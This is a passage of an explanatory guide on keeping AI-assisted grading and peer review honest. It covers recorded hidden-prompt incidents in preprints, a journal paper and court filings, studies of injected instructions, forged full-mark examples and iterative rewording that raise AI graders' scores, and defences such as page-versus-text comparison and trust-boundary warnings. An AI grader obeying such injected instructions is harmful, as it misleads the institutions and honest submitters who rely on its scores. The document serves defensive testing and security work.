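# Keeping AI-assisted evaluation honest when those being evaluated can manipulate the evaluator

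## AI graders, the people they judge, and what test security is

An AI grader is a language model that scores, reviews or ranks other people's work, either alone or as an aid to a human. Schools use AI graders on essays and exams, employers on job applications, and AI developers on the output of other models. They are also used in scientific publishing. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the large AI conferences, arranged for every paper at its 2026 meeting to receive an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews carry no scores, and senior committee members see them first.

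Many AI graders have no official standing, and an institution can have one in its process without having decided to use it. For example, a reviewer who is short of time pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for an assessment, and the journal may never find out. Lin cites an estimate that AI systems may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

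The submitter is the person, organisation or AI system whose work is under evaluation. Most of the difficulty arises because submitters want a good result and also write the text that the grader reads.

### How an AI grader reads a submission

The operator of a grader writes instructions that describe the task, the rubric (the list of criteria and what each is worth), and the form the answer should take. Software then extracts the text of the submission and places it next to those instructions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces the grade by repeatedly predicting a likely next token from everything before it and adding that token to the sequence.

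The grader draws its score *s* from a probability distribution *p*(*s* | *r*, *x*), which depends on both the operator's instructions and rubric, *r*, and the submission, *x*. A spreadsheet that adds up marks keeps its formula separate from the marks, so a mark of 7 cannot rewrite the formula. A language model has no such separation. Operators can put headings or tags around the submission, but these are more text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this trained tendency can fail.

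A submission can therefore contain a prompt injection, which is text that the grader obeys as an instruction instead of judging. In *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026), Michael Wooldridge, an AI professor at Oxford, describes the aim as "getting around guardrails or subverting the LLM's purpose" (LLM is short for large language model). Specialists call the injection *indirect* when the instruction arrives inside a document rather than from the person at the keyboard. This kind became widely known in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal webpage could lead Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce false information. Injection does not always work, and in Lin's own trial an explicit request for criticism was enough to defeat it.

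Hidden text is a separate trick, though the two are usually used together. A PDF file holds a layer of machine-readable text as well as instructions for drawing the page. A person sees the drawn page, but software usually reads the text layer, where white letters on a white background, or letters one point high, look the same as any others. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warned his colleagues in 2025 that an AI assistant summarising a brief "reads the full text layer rather than only what appears to the eye" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*).

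Hiding an injected instruction keeps people from noticing it but doesn't add to its effect on the model. The instruction is still an injection if it is printed in plain black type. Some invisible text is harmless, such as the text layer that often makes a scanned document searchable.

### The score and the thing it stands for

A licensing board wants to know whether a candidate can practise safely, and it takes her exam score of 82 as evidence that she can. Testing specialists say that a score is *valid* to the extent that the evidence supports such an interpretation.

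Interpreting a score depends on two links: the submission has to show what the submitter can do, and the score has to reflect the submission's quality. For a student's essay, this means that the essay shows the student's ability and earns the mark it deserves. People often lump together three kinds of conduct that affect these links differently.

Cheating on the work itself breaks the first. A student who buys an essay may hand in something that deserves its mark. The grader has read it correctly, but the student's claim to have written it is false.

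Manipulating the grader breaks the second link. Let *q*(*x*) be the quality of a submission *x* and *s*(*x*) its score. The manipulator replaces *x* with a version *x′* that is no better, *q*(*x′*) = *q*(*x*), but scores higher, *s*(*x′*) > *s*(*x*). Prompt injection is the crude way to do this. Presentation gaming, which means rewording or restyling a submission to raise its score without changing its substance, is harder to detect because it leaves no injected instructions in the document.

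Honest improvement raises *q* and *s* together and keeps both links intact. For example, a researcher who reads a harsh review, runs the missing experiment and resubmits is doing what the evaluation is meant to encourage.

Whether polishing a submission counts as honest improvement or presentation gaming depends on the rubric. Clarifying a muddled paragraph makes the work better if the rubric gives points for clarity. But if the only criterion is whether a proof is correct, a score that rises with the polish of the prose is a grading error, though nobody would accuse the writer of misconduct. Many submitters will polish in good faith and still gain the extra points, so presentation gaming is primarily a measurement problem and only secondarily a disciplinary one. By contrast, an instruction addressed to the grader is hard to explain as an attempt to write better.

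The distinction matters in practice because a plagiarism checker won't flag an injected instruction in an original paper, and a filter for injected instructions won't flag a bought essay.

### Recorded incidents

The best-known case concerns arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable verdict. Other accounts give 18 because they rely on separate searches. Lin ran keyword searches on 7 July and found one more paper than the newspaper had. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journal *Nature* announced 18 from its own search ten days after the first report. It places the *Nikkei* papers at 14 institutions in eight countries and the *Nature* papers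 at 44 institutions in 11. These figures probably differ so much because the first set covers only lead authors, while the second appears to cover all authors.

Lin sorted the 18 by content. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many used nearly identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors copied the idea from one another. *Nature* traced a possible origin to a November 2024 social media post in which a scientist at the chip company Nvidia suggested the tactic to authors tired of harsh machine-written reviews.

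Some authors withdrew their papers, and others defended the text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the practice after it had chosen its papers for 2025, and then found a handful of cases among them. ICML's *Publication Ethics* page calls such text scientific misconduct, but the organisers let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, authors had probably booked their travel, and rejection seemed too severe. The organisers contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board.

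Lin's search in July 2025 found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. By the autumn of 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, had published an article by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China that still contained hidden instructions to an AI reviewer. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed it out on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation. On 19 November 2026 the publisher confirmed that it had retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Jones's article, which appeared in the United States a day later, still describes the investigation as open. A second-hand account, Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden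 prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), adds that the authors confirmed putting the hidden text into a revised version of the manuscript. If so, any checks made between revision and publication failed to stop it.

Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who looks for errors and fraud in published research, searched a preprint for a telltale word and found a tiny text box inside a figure, exactly the same colour as the graph behind it. The journal version has no such box.

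The tactic has also appeared in court filings. On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut civil case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, filed a motion containing tiny white text that directed any AI model to agree with the filing and to work towards undoing a clerk's earlier decision against him. The court found the text "effectively invisible to a person reading the document", as quoted in EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026). A second filing repeated part of the hidden text. Both filings seemed to have more white space than his other pleadings, and the court found the text on close review, according to a court document quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

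When asked to explain himself, the plaintiff hid further messages in his replies. According to Masnick, the plaintiff said at the hearing that the original text was an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke. The court revoked his right to file electronically, though he may still file on paper, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The court ruled on 6 August, and CyberPeace's *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* suggests that the decision may be the first of its kind in the United States. Masnick mentions that a Brazilian labour court had already fined lawyers for the same thing in the first part of 2026.

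There is much less evidence of manipulation in job applications. Lin says in one sentence that applicants have put white-text instructions into résumés to deceive automated screening, but names no employer, date or outcome, so this is much weaker evidence than a court order or a retraction notice. The method would transfer easily to résumés, since software reads them too.

This evidence shows that people try to manipulate AI graders, but it gives very little indication of how many do. Lin rightly calls the count of 18 a lower bound and not an estimate of incidence, because an author can insert the text while reviewers have the manuscript and remove it before the paper becomes public. Conference submission systems are closed to outsiders, so a public search mostly catches people who forgot to remove the text. Keyword searches also find only the phrasings that the searcher thought of. The published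 paper of 2026 might mean that the practice is spreading, or only that more people are now looking for it.

### What test security is

Organisations that run high-stakes exams have dealt with dishonest candidates for decades, a practice they call test security. The *Handbook of Test Security*, edited by James Wollack and John Fremer, covers paper and computer-based exams, classroom tests and writing assessment, and includes case studies of real breaches. According to its publisher, this knowledge was previously scattered, often inside testing companies, so each programme had to work out its own system from scratch. Operators of AI graders are in much the same position today. Gregory Cizek, a specialist in educational measurement, calls test security "a fundamental aspect of ensuring the validity and defensibility of scores" in an endorsement of the book. On that view, security is meant to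 keep scores meaningful, and catching cheats is one way to do that.

Test security has four parts. *Prevention* makes cheating harder, for instance by locking up exam papers and checking candidates' identity at the door. *Detection* means looking for signs of cheating, such as two candidates giving the same improbable string of wrong answers. *Investigation* means finding out what caused those signs, hearing the candidate's account and deciding what to do about the score. *Deterrence* discourages cheating through penalties and a real prospect of being caught.

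The Connecticut case involved three of the four. Prevention was missing, because the electronic filing system accepted a document with invisible text. Detection depended on the court noticing some odd white space. For the investigation, the court ordered the plaintiff to explain and held a hearing at which he could offer his story about an audit. The penalty was the loss of electronic filing, which also served as a warning to others. ICML was in a weaker position in 2025, because detection came so late that the organisers thought the obvious penalty unfair.

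Much of this experience carries over to AI graders, but it comes from dealing with a different kind of cheating. Exam cheats typically steal the questions, copy from a neighbour or send a stand-in. These methods get better answers onto the page but leave the marking sound. A candidate can't influence how a machine scores a multiple-choice sheet against a key, but can influence an AI grader through the document it has to read.

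Human markers can be manipulated too. ICML compares a hidden prompt to a bribe, which an author is guilty of offering even though the reviewer should not accept it. The comparison describes the author's conduct well, but it fits an AI marker poorly. A reviewer who takes a bribe knows about it, has a reputation to lose and can be questioned afterwards, whereas a model that has followed an injected instruction returns a fluent, favourable review that may contain no sign of why it is favourable. A bribe also influences only one reviewer. A single model may be marking every submission, so wording that works on it once may work for anyone who learns of it.

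## Testing how far a grader can be manipulated

A manipulated grader's output can look normal, so an operator has to attack the grader deliberately to find out how vulnerable it is, before anyone's exam result or publication depends on it.

### The paired trial

The tester collects *n* submissions of the kind the grader will handle and makes a manipulated version of each. The grader then scores both versions *k* times, with the same model, instructions and text-extraction software that it will use in real operation. If *s̄*(*x*) is the average of the *k* scores for a submission *x*, the gain for pair *i* is

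*d*ᵢ = *s̄*(*x′*ᵢ) − *s̄*(*x*ᵢ)

Two figures summarise the trial:

mean gain = (1/*n*) × Σ *d*ᵢ

attack success rate = (1/*n*) × (number of pairs with *d*ᵢ > 0)

The operator needs both the mean gain in score and the success rate (the share of submissions whose scores rose). A mean gain of half a point could mean that every submission gained half a point, in which case the trick would give no advantage once everybody used it. It could also mean that one submission in ten gained five points, which could turn a few fails into passes. The success rate would be 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

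Published success rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) counts any rise in score, while *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) requires a rise of at least one point out of ten. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one rate for any rise in the average of eight reviews and another for rises that are also statistically significant. Some earlier work counted any loss of grading accuracy as a success. Li, Filippov and colleagues rightly object that a student whose mark falls after an injection has made the grader less accurate but gained nothing.

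It is easy to hold the substance of an answer constant when testing a prompt injection, because the tester only adds text to the answer. Presentation gaming is much harder to simulate without also changing the substance. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) examines how models that predict a paper's acceptance respond to edits. In its pilot, a language model rewrote 28 whole papers, and none of the rewrites passed the content checks. They had altered hedges, changed how a paper qualified its claims of novelty, or confused what the researchers intended with what they had achieved.

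The study then switched to editing single paragraphs. One of its authors inspected 79 rewritten texts that had passed the automated checks, without seeing their scores, and judged all of them valid. The same author examined 30 items that one checking model had accepted and a second had rejected, and found 13 invalid. An operator can copy both steps by using a second checker to find doubtful pairs and having a person judge a sample without seeing the scores. The manipulated version can be worse than the original but not better, since a higher score for a worse paper is also an error.

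Test submissions should be new to the grader. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 already decided conference papers from their titles alone, and it gave no wrong names. The older Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when five acceptances were expected. A grader that remembers a paper's outcome may repeat it however the tester changes the text, which would make the grader look harder to manipulate than it is.

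The trial also needs some submissions that the tester has made worse, because a grader that gave every paper 5 out of 10 would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Ranking Agreement* tried such a check on 93 papers, comparing the removal of a result with the removal of other text of similar length. Neither of its two acceptance predictors showed a detectable difference. This doesn't prove that the predictors ignore evidence, because 6 of the 20 removals inspected also left the paper incoherent, and the data are consistent with a real effect as large as that of an ordinary edit. Planting a definite error in an exam answer would be easier to control.

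### How much the grader disagrees with itself

A grader that samples its scores can give the same file different marks on different runs. The tester has to measure this variation before trying any manipulation, because a gain smaller than the variation could be luck.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by a University of Auckland team, led by Zongrui Yang, that measured how consistently AI models score the same paper. The models each reviewed 200 papers from the 2025 and 2026 meetings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

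Voss treats even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper as a basic failure of reviewing, which seems too harsh. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If each run had a 94.5% chance of producing a paper's usual score, independently of the others, all ten would agree for 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 57% of papers. But a one-point difference between runs is a serious problem in a manipulation trial, because most of the gains researchers have measured are about that size.

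The noise varies a lot between models. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had AI graders mark 52 attempts at open research problems four times each. All four runs gave the same overall grade for 86.5% of the attempts when GPT-6 Astra graded them and for 57.7% when Claude Opus 5.5 did. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models reviewed ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores was about half a point for four models and 1.24 points for the least consistent model.

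Such noise can easily hide the effect of revision. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), when each of seven graders scored the same work more than once, its scores differed by 2 to 5 percentage points on average. In the third round of revision, 76% of the score changes for Gemini 3.8 Flash were smaller than this difference, compared with 29% for GPT-6 Sol.

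Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran the most useful control in *Review Arcade*. They used an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, to score 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the review system for computational linguistics conferences. Before testing any edits, they had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly. The score ended higher for 27% of papers, lower for 28% and unchanged for the rest, so if any rise counts as a success, the success rate is 27% without any edits.

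Averaging over many runs makes the mean gain more precise, but it doesn't lower this floor. Averages seldom tie, so about half of all pairs would show a rise even if the manipulation had no effect. To account for this, a tester can grade each original in two separate batches, treat the second batch as if it were the manipulated version, and report how often it would count as a success. Comparing the number of rises with the number of falls also helps, because noise moves scores in both directions about equally.

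Regrading a file reveals nothing about a grader that always gives it the same score. For such graders, *Ranking Agreement* suggests making a change that can't matter. Adding a single space moved the scores of its two acceptance predictors about half as much as an ordinary rewrite did.

### Injected instructions and forged examples

Li, Filippov and colleagues tested injection on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed the student doesn't know the rubric or which model is grading, and must use the same added text for every question.

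The tests used three kinds of text. The first was a set of hand-written instructions meant, for example, to override the rubric or supply a false reference answer. The second was an instruction written by another language model, which tried it on practice answers and revised it according to the scores. The third used examples instead of commands. It placed 32 forged cases before the real answer, each showing a student's answer that received full marks and a justification for the score. Operators often show a grader a few marked answers to calibrate it, and the forgeries exploit the same tendency to follow precedent.

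The average success rate across five graders was 56.9%, but the differences between models matter more to someone choosing a grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Both kinds of instruction succeeded less than 10% of the time on it in every subject, though the forged examples still worked. The three commercial models were generally harder to manipulate than the two open-weight ones, but the open-weight models were also small (4 and 8 billion parameters), so the comparison doesn't show whether openness or size explains the difference.

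Forged examples were the most effective of the three overall. The automatically refined instructions did worse and were less consistent than the hand-written ones, probably because the attacking model received only a number, with no explanation of why an attempt failed. In one of the small open-weight models, the researchers also measured attention, the weighting that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The injected text received more attention than the rubric, and attention to the rubric fell.

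Any rise in score counted as a success, so some of the 56.9% must be noise. The low rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that chance rises were uncommon, at least for that grader. A warning in the grader's instructions reduced the rate, but it stayed above 30% for most models. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the average doesn't reliably predict how a newer grader would do. The result still shows why a trial should include forged examples, since a model that passes a test of only blunt commands may fail on them.

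### Rewording the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Their program wrote four new versions, collected six AI reviews of each, kept the best if it beat the current version, and repeated this five times. With one strategy, the program preserved the abstract's meaning. With another, it wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and with a third, it exaggerated the paper's claims. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI, with eight reviews before the change and eight after.

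With the best of the three strategies chosen for each paper, the average score rose for more than 60% of papers, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38%. Chance could explain much of the 60% figure, because even if rewording had no effect, the best of three versions would outscore the original 75% of the time, assuming no ties. The 38% figure is much stronger evidence, because three tests at the 5% level would produce a false positive for at most 15% of papers.

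Among the significant successes, scores rose by 1.31 points out of ten when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was. These figures exclude the failures, so they are not mean gains as defined above. If 38% of papers gained 1.31 points and the rest gained nothing, the mean gain would be about half a point.

Attempts to raise a paper's score succeeded more than 50% of the time when the AI reviewer had clearly rejected the paper, but less than 30% of the time when the paper was borderline. Regression to the mean may explain a little of this difference, since a paper that got low scores by chance at first will tend to do better next time. Averaging eight reviews should keep that effect small.

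The procedure took about five minutes and cost $1 for a ten-page paper. On one paper that had resisted the standard attack, a budget about 17 times larger raised the gain from half a point to about one and a half points. A trial on a small budget can therefore understate what a determined submitter could achieve.

Scores for journal papers were harder to manipulate. The researchers tried only one strategy, writing a new abstract, on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*. It raised scores significantly for 20% of the papers with Gemini 3 Flash, by an average of 0.66 points, and for 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini. That 5% is one paper in 20, which is what a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. The researchers suggest the effect was weaker because these papers are longer, so the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of the text.

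Abstracts that the program had tuned on one model or set of review instructions also worked on others, less often but with about the same gain when they succeeded. *Ranking Agreement* found much less transfer for small edits. Rankings by a simple classifier and one acceptance predictor had a correlation of 0.72 for whole papers but −0.01 for alternative edits to the same paper. Even for two predictors built on the same base model, the correlation was 0.60 for papers and only 0.05 for edits. These edits moved scores by little more than a point out of 100, so the finding doesn't contradict the transfer of rewordings that a program has selected for their large effect. But testers can't assume that the real grader will react to a manipulation as a cheaper stand-in did.

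### Revising the presentation of the whole paper

Yang and colleagues let their program revise far more of each paper. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods and results without changing the facts. It could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, the program read the AI reviews, chose changes in response, and kept the new version only if the reviews improved.

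This manipulation raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten on papers drawn from a collection of more than 500 recent preprints, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The share gaining at least one point was 87.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 79.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% with GPT-5-mini.

The repeated search seems to raise scores much more than a single rewrite does. On a subset of papers, with Claude Sonnet 4 reviewing, the full search added 1.53 points, compared with 0.33 for "paper laundering", a technique from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) in which a model rewrites a paper once after seeing a review. Anyone who runs such a search should grade the winning version again at the end, because a version can win partly through lucky scores.

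Reframing a paper's contribution worked better than polishing its prose. The program accepted 49% of rounds that repositioned the paper against earlier work, compared with 28% of those that polished the prose. Drawing attention to strengths was more reliable than answering criticism. The reviewer's assessment of the strengths improved in 86% of rounds, but its criticism of the weaknesses became harsher in 32%.

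In one example, the grader was clearly wrong to raise a paper's score. It first gave the paper 3 out of 10 and criticized it for using only two datasets. The revision described the two datasets as complementary but kept the same datasets and results. The grader then gave it 6 and listed the complementary datasets as a strength.

It is less certain that the substance stayed constant in all the papers. The 28 failed rewrites in *Ranking Agreement* showed that claims can change even when the numbers are locked. One of Yang and colleagues' strategies was to remove self-deprecating remarks, which sometimes disclose real limitations. If the program deleted any such disclosures, the papers became less candid while their scores rose, which would still be a grading error.

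### When a higher score reflects a better paper

Hatzel and colleagues found much smaller effects. They put papers through ten rounds of review and editing, allowing only cosmetic changes. Scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%, compared with 27% and 28% for unedited papers. The difference is real, but its standardised effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.20, which is conventionally considered small.

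| Experiment | What changed | What counted as success | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Filippov and colleagues | Instructions or forged examples added to exam answers | Any rise | 56.9% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract, best of three strategies | Any rise in the average of eight reviews | Over 60% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract, best of three strategies | Statistically significant rise | About 38% |
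| Yang and colleagues | Presentation of the whole paper | Rise of at least 1 point out of 10 | 75.1% |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Cosmetic edits | Any rise | 36% |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Nothing | Any rise | 27% |

Selection is the most likely reason for the gap between the cosmetic edits and the 75.1%. Yang and colleagues discarded revisions that didn't help, whereas *Review Arcade* kept any edit that was of a permitted type and matched the text it replaced, regardless of its effect on the score, and built the next round on it. The papers, reviewing models and scales also differed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the large threat comes from authors who can query the grader repeatedly, rather than from those who take a chatbot's advice once or twice.

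The *Review Arcade* team also told the editing model that it could do whatever it took to get the paper accepted, including inventing results. They expected a large gain, but scores rose for only 36% of papers and fell for 28%. This effect was weaker than that of the cosmetic edits, although it was clearer among rejected papers. The team suggest that the invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that safety training may have limited what the model was willing to invent. The model's edits support the second explanation, since they almost always added to the description of the methods and rarely included fabricated evidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model trained against fabrication uses such permission than of how a grader would treat a paper carefully falsified by a human.

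None of this shows whether the cosmetic edits improved the papers. Most were clarifications and some reorganised the text, and a rubric that rewards clarity should credit such changes.

Comparing the scores for each criterion helps show whether a higher score is an error. In the experiment with rewritten abstracts, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. Soundness covers the methods and whether the evidence supports the claims, and a new abstract can't fix a flawed experiment. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the originals by the researchers' measure. An operator who sees the same pattern has good reason to call it an error. If only the clarity score rises, the grader may be scoring correctly.

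Testing can also show how a grader responds to real defects. Yang and colleagues found that papers with concrete gaps, such as testing on only one dataset, stopped gaining at about 5.0 to 5.5 out of ten, however the program reframed them. The reviewing models' scores therefore still depended partly on the papers' substance.

Where doubt remains, human experts can grade a sample of pairs, with each expert seeing only one version of a submission. If the AI grader's scores rise but the experts' don't, the gain is spurious. Each version needs several experts because people also disagree. In the *Review Arcade* data, two human reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26.

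### How many pairs to grade

Suppose an operator wants to detect a mean gain of half a point on a ten-point scale. The number of pairs needed depends on two sources of variation. The first is grading noise, which has standard deviation *σ* for a single run. Averaging *k* runs reduces its variance to *σ*²/*k*, and because each gain is the difference between two averages, noise adds 2*σ*²/*k* to the variance of each gain. The second is variation in how much different submissions gain, which has standard deviation *τ*.

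By the usual convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level. This requires the gain *δ* to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*k*) / *δ*²

*Style over Substance?* gives two realistic values for *σ*, 0.5 for a steady grader and 1.24 for an unsteady one. The abstract experiment gives a rough estimate of *τ*. If 38% of papers gain 1.31 points and the rest gain nothing, the standard deviation of the gains is 0.64. With a steady grader and one run per version, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.41 + 0.50) / 0.25, or 29 pairs.

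| Runs per version | Pairs needed, *σ* = 0.5 | Pairs needed, *σ* = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 110 |
| 4 | 17 | 37 |
| 8 | 15 | 25 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed in small trials, so it is sensible to add two or three. Repeated runs help much more when the grader is noisy. They reduce the number of submissions the tester has to prepare, but not the total number of gradings. With the unsteady grader, 110 pairs graded once take 220 runs, while 25 pairs graded eight times take 400. The runs usually cost less than preparing the submissions, because someone has to check that the substance of each manipulated version hasn't improved. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI review at 5.8 cents, so 400 would cost about $23. Repeated runs are also the only way to tell whether a particular submission's gain exceeds the noise, which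 a meaningful success rate requires.

Estimating a success rate takes more pairs than estimating a mean gain. With 100 pairs and a true rate of 38%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points. Even if none of 50 manipulated submissions succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the kinds of manipulation the tester tried.

The result applies to one version of one grader. Guo compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus on 183 conference submissions and found that the share of submissions scored on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points. The share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, on 60 submissions. Guo concludes that operators have to revalidate score thresholds for each version. They should also retest resistance to manipulation, since it varies so much between models. New grading instructions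 are another reason to repeat the trial, because in *Review Arcade* changing the review prompt shifted the model's accuracy far more than rerunning the same prompt did. The tester can reuse the same pairs if they have stayed private.

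## Cleaning submissions and hardening the grader

An operator can protect a grader at several points between receiving a file and releasing a score. The first step is to clean the file so that the grader reads only what a person would see.

### Comparing the file with the page

White letters are one of many ways to hide text. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists eight methods that work in PDFs, including text underneath an image, text beyond the edge of the page, layers that are switched off, and fonts that draw every letter as a blank. A filter for white letters would miss most of them. Murray's program compares the file's text with the visible page, so it doesn't have to identify the hiding method.

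The program splits a document into blocks and searches each for passages that resemble any of ten phrases typical of injected instructions. When it finds one, it renders that part of the page as an image and reads the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR). It treats words that are stored in the block but missing from the OCR output as hidden, and raises an alarm if any of them fall within the suspicious passage.

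A paper about prompt injection can therefore include printed examples of attacks without being flagged, because OCR finds the same words on the page. Filters that check only the text can't distinguish visible words from hidden ones, and Murray notes that his own paper would probably trigger them. The comparison also avoids flagging scanned documents, because their invisible text layer matches the words in the image.

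The program found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray built as tests and in all 113 real ones he collected. It did not flag six documents with visible instructions. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases much like those on the program's list, so the result on them is weaker than it looks. The program would probably do worse on unfamiliar wording, and forged grading examples need not contain any such phrase. The collection is still much better evidence about job applications than Lin's single sentence about résumés, since it included 65 CVs, almost all with hidden text telling the model to recommend the candidate.

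Murray measured false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. The program flagged three (0.09%), all wrongly. OCR had misread non-English characters in two and deliberately tiny print in the third. An operator who receives many submissions in other scripts should expect a higher rate. The program found none of the hidden prompts that ICML's organisers had reported among accepted papers. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the program may have missed them. Each paper took about 68 seconds on a 2021 laptop.

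Comparing every block, suspicious or not, would remove the dependence on a phrase list, but it would also flag many harmless OCR errors. A simpler option is to discard the file's text and give the grader images of the pages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, point out that their white-text attack wouldn't reach such a grader. But software can read some text that people can't see. Murray found that OCR could read very slightly off-white letters on a white page, so his program blurs low-contrast areas first. Any misreading harms honest submitters, and the errors are likely to be worst in equations, dense tables and unusual scripts.

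A journal that cleans manuscripts before sending them out also protects reviewers who paste them into a chatbot without permission. The cleaning has to cover everything in the file, because Murray found that ChatGPT could read switched-off layers that a common extraction tool ignores. It also has to remove whole passages, since Murray's program sometimes marked only part of a hidden instruction, and deleting only that part could leave the rest.

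### Marking the submission as data

Comparing a submission's text with the visible page won't catch an instruction written in plain black type. To guard against one, the operator can put markers around the submission and tell the grader to treat everything between them as material to judge.

Li, Filippov and colleagues tested three such warnings and a combination of them. The first was a "trust boundary" before the student's answer, with an instruction to ignore any instructions inside the markers. The second came after the answer and listed common tricks to disregard. The third was a final reminder that only the official rubric and score range counted. The average success rate over all graders and attacks fell from 56.9% to roughly 44%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only grader whose average dropped below 30%. The warnings changed honest students' scores by less than 1%.

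The researchers suggest that a warning works better if the grader reads it before the attack. In the small model Qwen3-4B, the trust boundary cut the grader's attention to an injected instruction by 54.5%, while the later warnings cut it by about 28% and 32%. But the three warnings also differed in wording, and attention is only an indirect sign of what determines a score. Moving the same warning to different places in the prompt and comparing the scores would be a better test.

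Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found no benefit from similar measures. Their testing framework, RobustJudge, ran 15 attacks against OpenChat-3.5, a small, older open-weight model, as it graded translations. On average, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with no defence and between 61% and 63% of the time with markers, repeated reminders or a warning. Such a model may be worse at keeping to its operator's instructions.

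A fourth measure, retokenization, splits words into unusual fragments before the grader reads them, which disrupts attacks that depend on exact wording. It lowered the average to 17%, but an attack combining several tricks still succeeded every time. Earlier research found that retokenization also harms a model's performance on ordinary text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lower scores for every submission, which would hurt honest submitters too.

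The rest of the grading instructions also affects resistance to attacks. Under three published sets of instructions, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 13%, 1% and 43% of the time on average. The set with the 1% rate was the worst of the three for Mistral-7B, at 62%. Li, Xu and colleagues built their own set by changing one component at a time, such as the role or the criteria, and keeping whatever best resisted one attack. Across four models, attacks succeeded about 7% of the time on average with their set, compared with 19% to 25% with the published sets, although two of the published sets did better on OpenChat-3.5. An operator can use the same procedure, with the paired trial as the test.

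Retraining can fix a specific weakness, but only one the operator has already found. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that check solutions to problems and that accepted a lone punctuation mark, or an opening phrase with no solution after it, in up to 80–90% of cases. Researchers trained a grader on such empty answers, labelled as wrong, and its false acceptances fell almost to zero.

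### Guard models

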